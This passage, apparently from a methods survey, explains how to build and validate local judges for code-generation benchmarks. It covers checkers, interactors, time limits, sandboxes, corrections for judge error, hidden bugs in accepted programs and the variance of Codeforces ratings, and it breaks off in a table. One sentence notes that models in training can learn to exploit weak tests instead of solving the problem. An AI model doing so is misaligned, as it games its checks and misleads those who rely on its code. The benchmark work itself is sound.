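A researcher can often tell from the problem statement that any valid answer is accepted. Another way to check is to run several accepted programs on the same input and compare their outputs. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with two accepted programs and keeps a generated input only if the outputs match. A mismatch can mean that the problem has several right answers, but rounding, a flexible output format or a bug in one of the programs can also cause it.

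The method misses a problem with several right answers if the sampled programs happen to agree. In *Phone Numbers*, most programmers would probably cut off pairs from the left until two or three digits remain, which gives 12-34-567. Suppose 90% of accepted programs work this way. Eight programs chosen at random would then all do so 43% of the time, and twenty would 12% of the time. In those cases, the researcher would conclude that the problem has one right answer, and the judge would reject a model's correct program if it starts with a group of three.

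Tests that reject many programs known to be correct are another warning sign. Wang and colleagues trace such rejections in CodeContests to missing checkers as well as illegal inputs.

#### How model-written checkers fail

Some papers, such as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, leave out problems that need a checker, but most recent projects have a model write one. Fu and colleagues tried this on 700 problems and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. At first 334 checkers were valid, and 426 were valid after a model reviewed and corrected them. That still left 39% of the problems without a valid checker.

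Model-written checkers can be too lenient. The one for *Phone Numbers* in CodeContests+ deletes spaces before checking the groups and ignores a hyphen at the end of the line, so it would accept "1 2-34-567-", even though the space and the final hyphen are both invalid. Other checkers are too strict and reject valid answers they weren't written to handle.

*CodeHacker* tests checkers much as it tests validators. A model writes wrong outputs that look right and right outputs that look unusual. Because the model may misjudge which outputs are right, it works only with very small inputs, and a second model reviews its reasoning. On 1,000 problems with special judges, the corrected checkers raised the true positive rate from 95.5% to 96.6% and the true negative rate from 82.1% to 84.0%. Human experts wrote the checkers that the model could not write, such as those that must decide whether two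 networks are identical apart from their labels.

*AutoCode* describes a less demanding approach in which a model writes three checkers and the system keeps the one that judges 40 labelled outputs best. With GPT-5, skipping this selection raised the share of correct programs rejected from 1.2% to only 1.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Selection may help more with weaker models.

The simplest safeguard is to run known correct programs and discard any checker that rejects one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to model-written test suites for short programming tasks. The suites rejected 58% to 92% of correct solutions before filtering and, for most of the models, 5% or less afterwards. But only 5% to 39% of the suites passed the filter, and 43% of the weakest model's remaining suites were vacuous. A checker that accepts everything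 would also pass, so the researcher needs outputs known to be wrong as well.

The same study gives some reason for optimism about checkers. When the prompt stated a simple rule, models turned it into a working program almost perfectly. The rules for *Phone Numbers* are of this kind.

### Interactors

An interactor is harder to rebuild than a checker because it has to reply correctly to any query a program might send. *InteractBench* describes rebuilding interactors for 322 problems: 220 from Codeforces, 61 from ICPC contests, 24 from the IOI and 17 from AtCoder. Each problem has a precise message format and a limit on the number of queries.

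In one Codeforces problem, a collection holds two copies of every number from 1 to *n*, except for three numbers that appear only once. The program has to find those three using up to 150 queries, each of which returns the XOR of all the numbers in a range. Equal numbers cancel out under XOR, so the interactor stores only the three single numbers, even though *n* can be as large as 10¹⁸. It answers each query with the XOR of whichever of them lie in the range.

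#### Fixed and adaptive interactors

The interactor in that problem is fixed. An adaptive one is harder for an incorrect program to pass, as a guessing game shows. A program must find a secret number from 1 to 100 by asking whether the number is larger than some value. Six questions can separate at most 64 possibilities, so a program that guesses after six questions is right for at most 64 of the 100 secrets.

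With fixed secrets chosen at random, this program could pass one test 64% of the time, but all of ten tests only about 1% of the time. An adaptive interactor makes the program fail in a single test by always giving the reply that leaves more numbers possible. At least two numbers then remain after six questions, so the interactor can reject whichever one the program guesses.

The advantage is greater when errors are rare. A program that fails on one secret in 1,000 would pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time.

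An adaptive interactor is the wrong choice if the problem statement promises a fixed secret. A correct program may rely on random queries that almost always work against a fixed secret, and an interactor that changes the secret could make it fail. The interactors in *InteractBench* therefore adapt only where the statement allows it.

In one such problem, the program sends all its queries at once and the interactor leaves out one reply. The local interactor computes which numbers could still be the answer after each possible omission, then omits the reply that leaves the most. The program passes only if a single number remains and the program names it. The omission isn't chosen at random, so a rerun gives the same verdict.

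#### Building and checking them

The construction starts with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which both write test generators from the problem statement. GPT-5.2 picks one, and the generator produces 100 fixed tests per problem. The two models then write interactors, and each candidate has to judge 45 programs:

- 15 human programs that the official judge accepted
- 15 human programs that the official judge rejected
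- 15 programs with small deliberate faults, such as stopping too early or exceeding the query limit by one

The candidate must match all 30 official verdicts and reject all 15 faulty programs. If it fails, the models get feedback based on a record of the run and try again. After three rounds, 31 problems (about 10%) were still unresolved and went to experienced competitive programmers.

In one of those problems, the program must find a hidden list of numbers, each from 1 to 4. In each query, it picks three positions and receives the area of a triangle whose side lengths are the numbers there, or 0 if no such triangle exists. If the replies can't determine the list, the right answer is −1. The model-written interactor wrongly treated any list of four or more numbers as determinable if three of them could form a triangle. The lists 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 1, 4 give the same reply to every query,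 so the interactor rejected programs that correctly answered −1. The experts replaced the rule and tested the new one on every possible list of three to nine numbers.

Matching all 45 verdicts is a demanding test, but an interactor that passes it can still be wrong on any one problem. An interactor that wrongly accepts 18% of faulty human programs has about a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting all 15 it is tested on. The models also revised their interactors until the interactors passed, so the 45 programs are not an independent check.

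The final audit is more independent. Where a site permitted it, the team submitted five model-written programs per problem by hand and compared the official verdicts with its own. Five programs provide little evidence about a single problem, but the full set could include up to 1,610 programs, enough to reveal a common fault.

#### What the benchmark measured

Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 55.4% of the problems on the first attempt and GPT-5.2 solved 54.2%. The published percentages fit a total of 298 problems, which is the full 322 minus the 24 from the IOI. A newer model's score is therefore probably comparable with this table only if it leaves out the IOI problems.

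The team also rewrote 150 of the problems so that the program received the hidden data at the start. GPT-5.2 scored 76.7% on these versions and 51.1% on the interactive originals. A benchmark that drops interactive problems because they are hard to judge therefore leaves out problems on which models do worse, so its scores will be higher than they would be on whole contests.

For GPT-OSS-120B, 40% of failed runs ended with the program idle. In some of these runs, the program was waiting for input that the interactor would never send. A waiting program uses almost no processor time, so a judge needs a limit on elapsed time as well as processor time to stop it.

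### Time limits

CPU time is the time a processor spends running a program, and wall-clock time is the total time that passes from start to finish. If two programs share a core and each needs 1.2 seconds of CPU time, both may take 2.4 seconds of wall-clock time. A judge with a two-second limit would then reject both programs if it measured wall-clock time but accept them if it measured CPU time. The judge in *InteractBench* limits CPU time and adds a looser wall-clock limit to stop programs that hang.

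CPU time still depends on the processor, a problem that Quan and colleagues avoid by judging on Codeforces. In the example below, the limit is two seconds, the slower machine takes 25% longer than the official one, and the faster machine takes 30% less time.

| Program | Official judge | Slower machine | Faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted officially | 1.80 s, accepted | 2.25 s, **rejected** | 1.26 s, accepted |
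| Too slow officially | 2.40 s, rejected | 3.00 s, rejected | 1.68 s, **accepted** |

If the site shows run times for past submissions, the researcher can run some of the same programs locally and scale the limit by the typical ratio of local to official run time. On the slower machine the limit becomes 2.5 seconds, and both programs get the official verdict. But programs don't all slow down by the same amount, as the processor upgrade at QOJ showed, so some programs near the limit will still get the wrong verdict.

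Without official run times, the researcher can base the time limit on a reference solution. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, sets the limit at three times the slowest reference solution's time on its longest test. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses a tighter rule, averaging the times of eight simultaneous runs of the reference on each test and adding 0.1 seconds to the largest average.

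If the reference solution takes 0.4 seconds, the first rule sets a limit of 1.2 seconds and the second a limit of 0.5 seconds. A correct program that takes 0.8 seconds, twice as long as the reference, therefore passes under the first rule and fails under the second. The first rule is meant mainly to stop endless loops, and the second to exclude slower algorithms.

For many contest problems, the exact time limit matters little. In the earlier largest-sum problem, the slow program would take about 20 seconds if it checked a billion stretches a second, while the efficient one needs a small fraction of a second, so any limit between one and ten seconds separates them. The limit needs careful calibration when the intended solution is not much faster than the solutions it should reject.

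#### Programming languages

The same algorithm usually runs more slowly in Python than in C++. *PROBE* therefore sets a separate time limit for each language, while *InteractBench* relaxes the limits for Python and Java. With those limits, GPT-5.2 solved 54% to 57% of the problems in each of the four languages tested.

Whether to relax a limit depends on what the score is for. A benchmark of algorithmic skill can reasonably give Python more time. But if the original site gives every language the same limit, a local judge with a longer one will accept Python programs that the site would reject, so its results will not be comparable with the site's.

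#### Variation between runs

Even on one machine, a program's run time varies. *TRACE* (2025) reports variation typically below 3% after assigning each program to the least busy core and averaging five runs. That is enough to change some verdicts. If a program takes 1.96 seconds on average and its run times have a standard deviation of 3%, it will exceed a two-second limit in about a quarter of runs. If five tests are that demanding, it will pass all five only 24% of the time.

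Repeating a failed run reduces wrongful failures, but it also lets more programs pass that are too slow. If one success in three runs is enough, this program will fail a given test less than 2% of the time. But a program that averages 2.04 seconds, and should fail, will pass a given test 59% of the time instead of 26%. A researcher who repeats runs should therefore apply the same rule to every model.

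Running many programs at once adds more variation. Programs on different cores still share memory and some of the processor's cache, so measuring CPU time doesn't remove the effect. There are several ways to reduce it:

- *AutoVecCoder* (2026) describes a sandbox with 64 dedicated cores that ties each run to one of them.
- The judge in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* never runs more programs than it has cores, and it runs on a separate machine from the language model.
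- For *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), which times computer-checked proofs, the team measured every reference proof three times before setting limits.

A fast machine can distort scores even if its timings are steady. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares a local judge with another execution service on the same programs. The local judge was much faster, which inflated pass@1 when the time limits were tight. The local judge's timings also varied between runs, partly because many programs finished in under 0.1 seconds, so small delays made up a large share of the running time.

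### What a container fixes

A container packages the compiler, its settings and the libraries so every researcher builds a program the same way. This prevents several differences unrelated to speed. Codeforces judges programs on Windows, and *CodeHacker* lists the settings it copied from Codeforces.

In C++, a `long` has 32 bits with Codeforces' Windows compilers but normally 64 bits on Linux. A program that stores the sum of three entries of a billion each in a `long` will therefore give a wrong answer on Codeforces and the right one on a typical Linux judge. *InteractBench* uses a Linux compiler, so its judge could accept such a program.

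Codeforces also gives programs 256 megabytes of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. A common default on Linux is 8 megabytes. A program that makes 200,000 nested calls at 100 bytes each needs 20 megabytes, so it would run on Codeforces and crash on a Linux judge with that default.

A third setting, `ONLINE_JUDGE`, matters mainly when checking a judge with human-written programs. Some contestants write code that reads from a local file unless this setting is present, so without it a correct program may look for a file that doesn't exist.

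The sandbox, which stops a program from harming the machine, can change verdicts too. Fu and colleagues ran the same 8,234 problems through Firejail, a general-purpose sandbox, and through one they had built for judging. 6,851 passed under Firejail and 7,058 under their own sandbox, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Their sandbox allows 78 kinds of request to the operating system for C and C++ and 312 for Python, and stops any program that makes another kind. If the list were too short, the sandbox would reject correct programs. The local judge for LiveCodeBench Pro, by Zheng and colleagues, reports forbidden requests as a separate result, which makes such cases easy to find in the logs.

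Someone who moves a container to a new machine can keep the checkers, interactors and compiler settings, but has to rerun the reference solutions and reset the time limits. This is because a container does not change the processor or stop other programs from competing for memory.

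## Measuring how far a local judge can be trusted

Even a carefully built local judge will sometimes give a different verdict from the official one. A researcher can measure how often this happens by running programs through it whose official verdicts are on record, and can then estimate how much the errors change a model's score.

### Testing the judge on programs with known verdicts

The test needs programs that the official judge accepted and programs that it rejected. In this invented example, the researcher has 200 of each:

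| Official verdict | Accepted locally | Rejected locally |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 190 | 10 |
| Rejected | 20 | 180 |

The local judge's true positive rate, *s*, is 190/200 = 95%. Its true negative rate, *c*, is 180/200 = 90%.

Old contest submissions are the easiest source of programs with known verdicts. He et al. took human-written programs and their Codeforces verdicts from a public dataset. Programs newly written by a model have no verdicts, so the team submitted those to Codeforces. Ten programs from each of three models for each of 600 problems come to 18,000 submissions, which take 72 days at 250 a day. For AtCoder problems, the team could run the official tests that the site used to publish.

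The choice of wrong programs affects *c*. Almost any test will catch a program that fails everywhere, but a program with one rare bug is much harder to catch, so a researcher who collects only obvious failures will overestimate *c*. The benchmark in *Beyond the Verdict* therefore includes rejected programs from five score bands, from those that fail most official tests to near misses.

### What the errors do to a score

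Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 30% of them are correct. With the rates above, the local judge accepts 285 of the 300 correct programs and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. The model's score is therefore 355 out of 1,000, or 35.5%. If *p* is the true pass rate, the general formula is

observed rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

A model with a true rate of 60% scores 61%, with 57 points from its correct programs and 4 from its wrong ones. The weaker model gains 5.5 points and the stronger one gains 1, because the weaker model writes more wrong programs for the judge to accept by mistake. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 25.5.

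| True pass rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 60% | 61.0% |
| 90% | 86.5% |

Above a true rate of about 67%, the judge's wrongful rejections outnumber its wrongful acceptances, so the model's score is too low. The models' ranking doesn't change as long as *s* and *c* are the same for all of them.

A researcher who knows *s* and *c* can solve the formula for the true rate:

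*p* = (observed rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

For the weaker model, this gives (0.355 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.255/0.85 = 30%.

Epidemiologists use the correction, which dates from 1978, to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores in which one language model grades another's answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation. The algebra also holds for a test suite, because a suite also sorts answers into right and wrong, and it can pass wrong answers or fail right ones.

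The formula applies to pass@1. For pass@*k*, the effect of false positives also depends on how correlated the judge's errors are. Suppose a model writes eight wrong programs for a problem it can't solve, and *c* is 90%. If the judge's errors were independent, it would accept at least one of the eight 57% of the time. But programs with the same bug tend to pass or fail together. If all eight shared one bug, the chance would be 10%, so the real figure is probably between the two.

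### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable if the researcher has tested the judge on only a few programs, especially when the model is weak. In the company's check, StepFun's judge accepted all the correct programs and rejected 49 of 53 failed ones, so *s* is about 100% and *c* about 92%. The correction lowers Step 3.5 Flash's C++ accuracy from 86.1% to 85.0%, and would lower a weaker model's score on the same tests from 20% to 13.5%. But with only 53 failed programs, the true value of *c* could be between about 82% and 97%. The weaker model's true accuracy could then be between 2% and 18%, while Step 3.5 Flash's would stay between 83% and 86%.

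With even fewer examples, the formula can produce an impossible score. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies it to a judge that decides whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one dataset, only three items were known to be missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

#### Error rates that differ between models

A larger sample doesn't help if the error rates come from the wrong kind of program. Many researchers measure *s* and *c* on human programs because those are easy to get, but models make different mistakes. In a study by He and colleagues, a larger share of wrong model programs than of wrong human programs were too slow. Ma and colleagues found that model errors cluster around a few shared weaknesses, while human errors vary much more. Tests will catch a larger share of wrong programs from models than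 from humans if they cover those weaknesses, and a smaller share if they don't.

Error rates can also differ between models. *CodeHacker* gives each model's scores before and after the team strengthened its tests, so these differences can be estimated. If the stronger tests are right about every program, the last column shows the share of each model's wrong programs that the old tests accepted.

| Model | Old tests | Stronger tests | Wrong programs accepted by old tests |
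|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 61.9% | 59.7% | 5.5% |

The old tests accepted a larger share of DeepSeek's wrong programs when the model had reasoned first, possibly because reasoning removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones. If so, a single value of *c* would overcorrect some models and undercorrect others.

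The true positive rate can vary even more. On problems at the third of seven difficulty levels, the HardTests suite accepted 93% of the correct programs from GPT-4o but only 75% of those from the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The small model solves few problems at that level, so faulty tests for a few of them could lower its rate considerably.

Such differences can create a false lead. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 50% and *s* is 95% for both, but the judge catches 95% of the first model's wrong programs and only 85% of the second's. The models then score 50% and 55%. If the researcher corrects both scores with an average *c* of 90%, they become 47% and 53%, and the false lead grows from five points to almost six.

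*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an error in the shared rates is divided by *s* + *c* − 1, so it grows as the judge gets worse. The judges in the study were language models that graded answers to exam questions. In biology, *s* + *c* − 1 for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A comparison that used the same correction for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. Test suites are usually much better judges. In the worked example, *s* + *c* − 1 is 0.85, so the division makes an error only about 1.2 times as large.

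#### Checking each model's own programs

A researcher who can make a few hundred official submissions can avoid the shared rates altogether. For each model, the researcher submits a random sample of the programs that the local judge accepted and another of those it rejected. For the model that scored 35.5%, about 80% of the first sample and 2% of the second would turn out to be correct:

0.355 × 0.80 + 0.645 × 0.02 ≈ 30%

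With 100 programs in each sample, this takes 200 submissions per model, which fits within a day even under the reported Codeforces cap. In Fiedler's simulations, a related method that uses labelled answers from each model remained reliable when the judge's error rates differed between models. When those rates differed greatly, using the same error rates to correct every model's results was worse than not correcting them.

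### Wrong programs that official tests accept

Official tests also miss bugs, so the official verdict, treated as the truth so far, can be wrong. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from a benchmark. The problem is to repeatedly remove neighbouring pairs from a list, scoring the difference between the two numbers each time, and find the highest possible total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one program that had passed all the tests printed the correct answer, 159. Another that had also passed printed 167 because it had counted pairs that are never next to each other.

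*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such programs among AtCoder's accepted submissions. It used coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. Each agent saw only a problem statement and one human solution, and wrote up to 50 test inputs. It had no access to the official tests, their verdicts or the programs being examined.

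The study covers 106 AtCoder problems of medium difficulty, each with a single correct output for any input. It uses the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 20,375.

#### How the team confirmed each bug

AtCoder had accepted one of the buggy programs, which looks for repeated pieces of text. On the two-letter text "aa", it prints 0 instead of 1. To call the program wrong, the team needed to know that "aa" is a legal input and that 1 is the right answer.

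Tests by the agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, initially exposed 746 accepted programs whose errors the official tests had not shown. The team dropped ten because the official tests had made them run out of time on its machine. It then applied these checks:

- **Legal input.** A validator, written from the problem statement alone, had to accept the input. The validator itself first had to accept every official input and reject an empty one. None of Codex's findings failed this check.
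- **Expected output.** The team ran eight accepted human solutions and took the majority answer as correct.
- **Repeated failure.** The program had to fail again on a fixed Linux machine. This removed seven programs.
- **A wider vote.** The team ran up to 80 accepted programs for the same problem. If most of them agreed with the suspect program, the team withdrew the accusation. This removed 125 programs. Brute-force solutions settled other disputes.
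- **Rounding.** The team removed 15 programs whose answers differed only by a small numerical error.

That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the sample. Of these, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. They came from 74 of the 106 problems, so a few badly tested problems can't explain the result.

The wider vote cleared 125 programs, 123 of them from a single problem on which the eight reference solutions disagreed with most of the larger group. A researcher who relied only on those eight would have wrongly flagged all 123.

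As a final check, a language model wrote new solutions without seeing the expected outputs. Their outputs matched the expected output for every wrong answer on the list, and a separate review confirmed the cause of each crash. But solutions written by models can share a misunderstanding. On one problem, the new solution misread the statement the same way the faulty programs had, and a brute-force check exposed the error.

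#### What five agents found together

The other four agents found between 514 and 597 wrong programs each. Together, the five found 906 distinct wrong programs, or 4.4% of the sample. One of the researchers checked 203 of these by hand and overturned none of the verdicts.

The team discarded another 1,094 programs because every input that broke them was illegal. Without the validators, those programs would have more than doubled the total. Some of them may also fail on legal inputs, but the team didn't look for replacement inputs, so 906 is a minimum for this sample. The rate for AtCoder as a whole could be higher or lower, because the sample contains only 8.9% of the accepted C++ programs for these problems.

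The agents' tests caught almost as many known bugs as the official ones. Xie and colleagues used 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected and that at least one set of tests in the study showed to be wrong. The official tests caught 93.6% of them, and the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2%. Random tests, with the same limit of 50 inputs, caught 82.7%.

The official figure is below 100% mainly because the team didn't count timeouts, and many of the remaining programs still failed the official tests only by running out of time. Another 154 no longer failed any official test on the team's machine. Leaving those out raises the largest gap to 2.1 points.

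These results support using agent-written tests alongside official tests, but not in place of them. The official tests caught 1,136 known wrong programs that Codex's tests missed. Because the comparison leaves out timeouts, it also doesn't measure how well the agents' tests catch slow programs.

#### New Codeforces problems

Xie and colleagues also tried the method on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026 whose official tests were unavailable, which is when a benchmark maker would need it most. Language models had made 1,964 attempts at these problems, and 596 of the resulting programs compiled and passed the samples. The team found 63 wrong programs among those 596 using six sets of tests, including the samples.

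| Source of tests | Share of the 63 caught with up to 50 inputs |
|---|---|
| Claude Code agent | 95.2% |
| CodeContests+ method | 80.9% |
| EvalPlus-style method | 71.1% |
| CodeContests method | 50.5% |
| Random generator | 45.3% |
| Sample tests | 0% |

The percentages are relative because the pool contains only programs that at least one of the six sets caught. The agent's tests caught 60 of these 63. If the 596 programs included another 37 wrong ones that every set missed, its tests would have caught 60 out of 100, but the table would still show 95.2%. The sample tests score zero because every program in the pool had already passed them.

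The agent's own discoveries did not inflate its score, because another set of tests also caught every program in the pool. However, the agent's lead over CodeContests+ is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 3 to 33 percentage points, but when only 20 inputs are used, the interval includes zero.

The CodeContests+ figure also comes from the team's own version of that method, not from the published tests. In a separate experiment with a different language model, the team ran this version four times and the share it caught ranged from 16% to 68%, so one run is a poor guide to how well the method usually works.

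Submitting all 596 programs to Codeforces would take three days at 250 a day. It would reveal any wrong programs that all six sets missed, but only if the official tests catch them.

#### Evidence from another judge

The Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese contest site, provides similar evidence. As on Codeforces, users can try to break accepted programs. UOJ adds each successful input to the problem's tests and rejudges every program that had full marks. Users have found more than 2,000 errors this way.

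Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, asked language models to break 5,060 programs that still had full marks. After repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of them. The team deliberately took more programs from problems where users had already found many errors, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole site. But it shows that bugs can survive years of attacks by experienced programmers.

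Xu and colleagues estimate that checking all of UOJ's roughly 100,000 submissions a year by attacking each program separately would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging. In the AtCoder study, an agent wrote one set of tests for each problem, typically in 6 to 23 minutes, and the team could then run those tests on any number of programs.

### Matching the official judge or being right

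Quan and colleagues describe the Codeforces verdicts behind CodeElo as "absolutely accurate feedback" and claim "zero false positives". Both claims hold only if the official verdict defines correctness. If a correct program is instead one that gives the right output for every legal input, some accepted programs are false positives, and CodeElo cannot detect them.

Wrongly accepted programs may have only a small effect on a pass rate. If 4.4% of a model's accepted programs were wrong, as in the AtCoder sample, correcting for them would lower a score of 30% to 28.7%. But that sample contains programs people wrote for AtCoder problems, and the rate for models on Codeforces could be quite different.

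A local judge can therefore be designed either to reproduce the official verdict or to decide whether a program is correct. The choice affects what researchers do when an officially accepted program fails a new test. CodeContests-O treats the failure as a sign that the test is faulty and asks the model to repair it. Xie and colleagues treat it as a sign that the official judge may have been wrong and investigate. *Beyond the Verdict* combines the two approaches, using the official verdict unless the program fails on a checked, legal input.

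Matching the official judge matters when a score will be compared with official results, such as the human scores behind a Codeforces rating. It also matters when a researcher adds a new model to an old table or tries to reproduce a published score.

Being right matters more than matching the official judge when someone will rely on the programs themselves. A company that wants to know how often a model's code works gains nothing from copying an official judge's mistakes. In training, false positives reward a model for wrong programs, and Ma and colleagues warn that models can learn to exploit weak tests instead of solving the problem. False positives also harm a dataset of supposedly correct solutions, because its makers may later use those solutions to compute expected outputs.

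The choice also affects how to read the judge's error rates. If 4% of officially accepted programs are wrong, a perfect judge would reject them and appear to have a true positive rate of only 96%. On problems without special judges, the strengthened tests in *CodeHacker* accept 95.9% of officially accepted programs, down from 96.0%. *CodeHacker* attributes the drop to hidden bugs in those programs. That may be correct, but telling a hidden bug from a faulty test requires checking the individual programs.

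A researcher can serve both aims by keeping two sets of tests. The first reproduces official verdicts as closely as possible and gives a score that can be compared with earlier results. The second adds inputs that have passed checks like those in the AtCoder study. If a model scores 60% on the first set and 57% on both together, the three-point difference shows how much of its score depends on gaps in the official tests.

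This works for wrong answers and crashes, but less well for slow programs. If an accepted program runs out of time on a new input, the organisers may have meant to exclude its algorithm and failed to, or they may have been willing to accept it. Xie and colleagues left timeouts out of their bug counts because nobody can recover what the organisers intended. For time limits, a local judge can usually do no better than match the official verdict.

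## What repeated local runs show about ratings

A model's Codeforces rating can move by hundreds of points even if every verdict is right, because it also depends on the choice of contests, the submission times the researcher assigns to the model, and chance variation between runs. To measure these effects, a researcher has to score the same model many times, which a local judge makes practical. The researcher can measure some of them without new runs by saving the verdicts and recalculating the rating under different assumptions.

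### From a place in a contest to a rating

Codeforces bases its ratings on Elo, a system devised for chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. According to MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System [updated on October 2015]*, a contestant rated 200 points above another wins about 75% of the time, and one rated 400 points above wins about 90%.

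If a model has rating *r* and a human has rating *r*ᵢ, the human's chance of finishing ahead of the model is 1/(1 + 10^((*r* − *r*ᵢ)/400)). Adding up these chances for every human in the contest gives the number of people who should finish ahead. CodeElo and *When Elo Lies* (February 2026), a study of why model ratings vary, set this sum equal to the model's actual place, *m*, and solve for *r*:

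*m* = Σ 1/(1 + 10^((*r* − *r*ᵢ)/400))

If a model competes against five humans rated 1200, 1400, 1600, 1800 and 2000 and comes second, a computer tries different values of *r*, the model's rating, until the humans' chances of beating the model add up to 2. At *r* = 1712, those chances are 0.05, 0.14, 0.34, 0.62 and 0.84, which add up to 2 apart from rounding, so the model's rating for this contest is 1712. If it had come first, its rating would have been 1961.

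Codeforces' own formula adds 1 to the sum, because a contestant whom nobody beats is in place 1, not place 0. In a field this small, the extra 1 makes a large difference:

| Place among six | Equation above | With Codeforces' extra 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1961 | No finite rating |
| 2 | 1712 | 1961 |
| 3 | 1488 | 1712 |
| 4 | 1239 | 1488 |
| 5 | No finite rating | 1239 |
| 6 | No solution | No finite rating |

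In the middle column, moving up one place between fourth and first raises the rating by 224 to 249 points. If solving one more problem moves the model past a single human, its rating for the contest rises by more than 200 points.

Real contests have far more contestants, so moving up one place usually changes a rating much less. Against 1,000 humans all rated 1500, 100th and 101st place differ by only two points. But first place gives 2700 and second gives 2579, so a strong model's rating still depends heavily on the top few places. The extra 1 also matters most there, since it would raise the second-placed model from 2579 to 2700.

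Solving one more problem can also matter in the middle of a large field, because many people solve the same number of problems. If an extra solution moves the model from 300th place to 100th, its rating for that contest rises from 1647 to 1882, which adds about 24 points to an average over ten contests.

A human's rating changes more slowly than a model's. Suppose a sixth human, rated 1600 and with an expected place of 3.5, joins the five in the example and wins. Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, √(3.5 × 1) ≈ 1.87, and finds the rating that would make 1.87 the expected place, which is about 2000. It then moves the contestant halfway there, to about 1800, before a small correction that keeps ratings from inflating. A model with the same win gets 1961 for the contest, regardless of its earlier results. A model's rating from only a few contests is therefore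 much less stable than a human's.

### How many contests a rating needs

If a model's ratings vary between contests as much as most did in CodeElo, with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, the uncertainty depends on the number of contests as follows:

| Contests | Standard error of the average rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300–500 points |
| 5 | 134–224 |
| 10 | 95–158 |
| 20 | 67–112 |
| 37 | 49–82 |
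| 54 | 41–68 |

OpenAI based o3's rating of 2724 on 12 contests. If o3's results varied as much as those in CodeElo, that rating had a standard error of roughly 90 to 140 points.

Part of the variation comes from the contests, since some sets of problems suit a model better than others. The rest comes from the model, which writes different programs each time. A researcher can't separate the two with a single run. Suppose the model in the five-human example always solves the easy problems and has a 50% chance of solving one harder problem. It comes second if it solves that problem and third if it doesn't, so each run is equally likely to give a rating of 1712 or 1488.

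Running every contest several times shows how much of the spread in ratings is due to chance. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but only more contests reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

Two models are easier to compare if they face the same contests. A contest with many geometry problems might lower both ratings by 200 points without changing the gap between them. The researcher should therefore subtract one rating from the other for each contest and calculate the standard error of those differences. That standard error will often be smaller than the standard errors of the separate ratings would suggest.

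Once the verdicts and human results are on disk, researchers can recalculate a rating without new submissions to Codeforces. inclusionAI, the group that develops AReaL, an open-source system for training language models, provides a script for this. It loads past ratings, problem details and contest data from local files and calculates a rating from the model's programs. A researcher can leave out a contest or allow more attempts and see the new rating almost immediately.

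### What *When Elo Lies* measured

*When Elo Lies* built its own judging pipeline, citing limited access to judging and hidden tests. It started with 571 problems, found official solutions for 536, and dropped 111 of those as unverifiable, leaving 425.

Calculating a rating requires complete contests, because the human totals include points from every problem. The team therefore kept only the 260 problems that made up 37 complete contests and discarded 165 other usable problems. The 260 problems have 13,691 generated tests, about 53 each, and language models also wrote the checkers.

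The 37 contests that survived intact may not be typical. The original 571 problems would fill about 81 contests of seven problems each. The team had to drop about a quarter of the problems, and if those had been scattered at random, only about ten contests would have survived intact. The unusable problems were therefore probably concentrated in certain contests. If those contests had more interactive problems, for example, the remaining ones would be easier for models, which do worse on interactive problems.

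The study covers five models and three runs. With one program per problem, it requires 3,900 programs and about 205,000 test runs. If each test run takes one second, 64 processor cores can finish them all in under an hour. Submitting the programs at 250 a day would take 16 days.

The team reports the largest change that each of three choices made to a model's rating:

| What changed | Largest change in rating |
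|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 points |
| Contest division | 1,122 points |
| Repeated run on identical contests | 349 points, in the average rating |

On the Elo scale, a player 394 points ahead should win about nine times out of ten, and one 1,122 points ahead should almost never lose. But these are the largest changes among five models, so the typical change was smaller.

#### Submission order

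The order of submission matters because later solutions earn fewer points. Suppose a model solves four problems worth 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 points and submits one program every 20 minutes. Each problem loses 0.4% of its starting value per minute.

| Assumed order | Points |
|---|---|
| Easiest first, at 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes | 4,860 |
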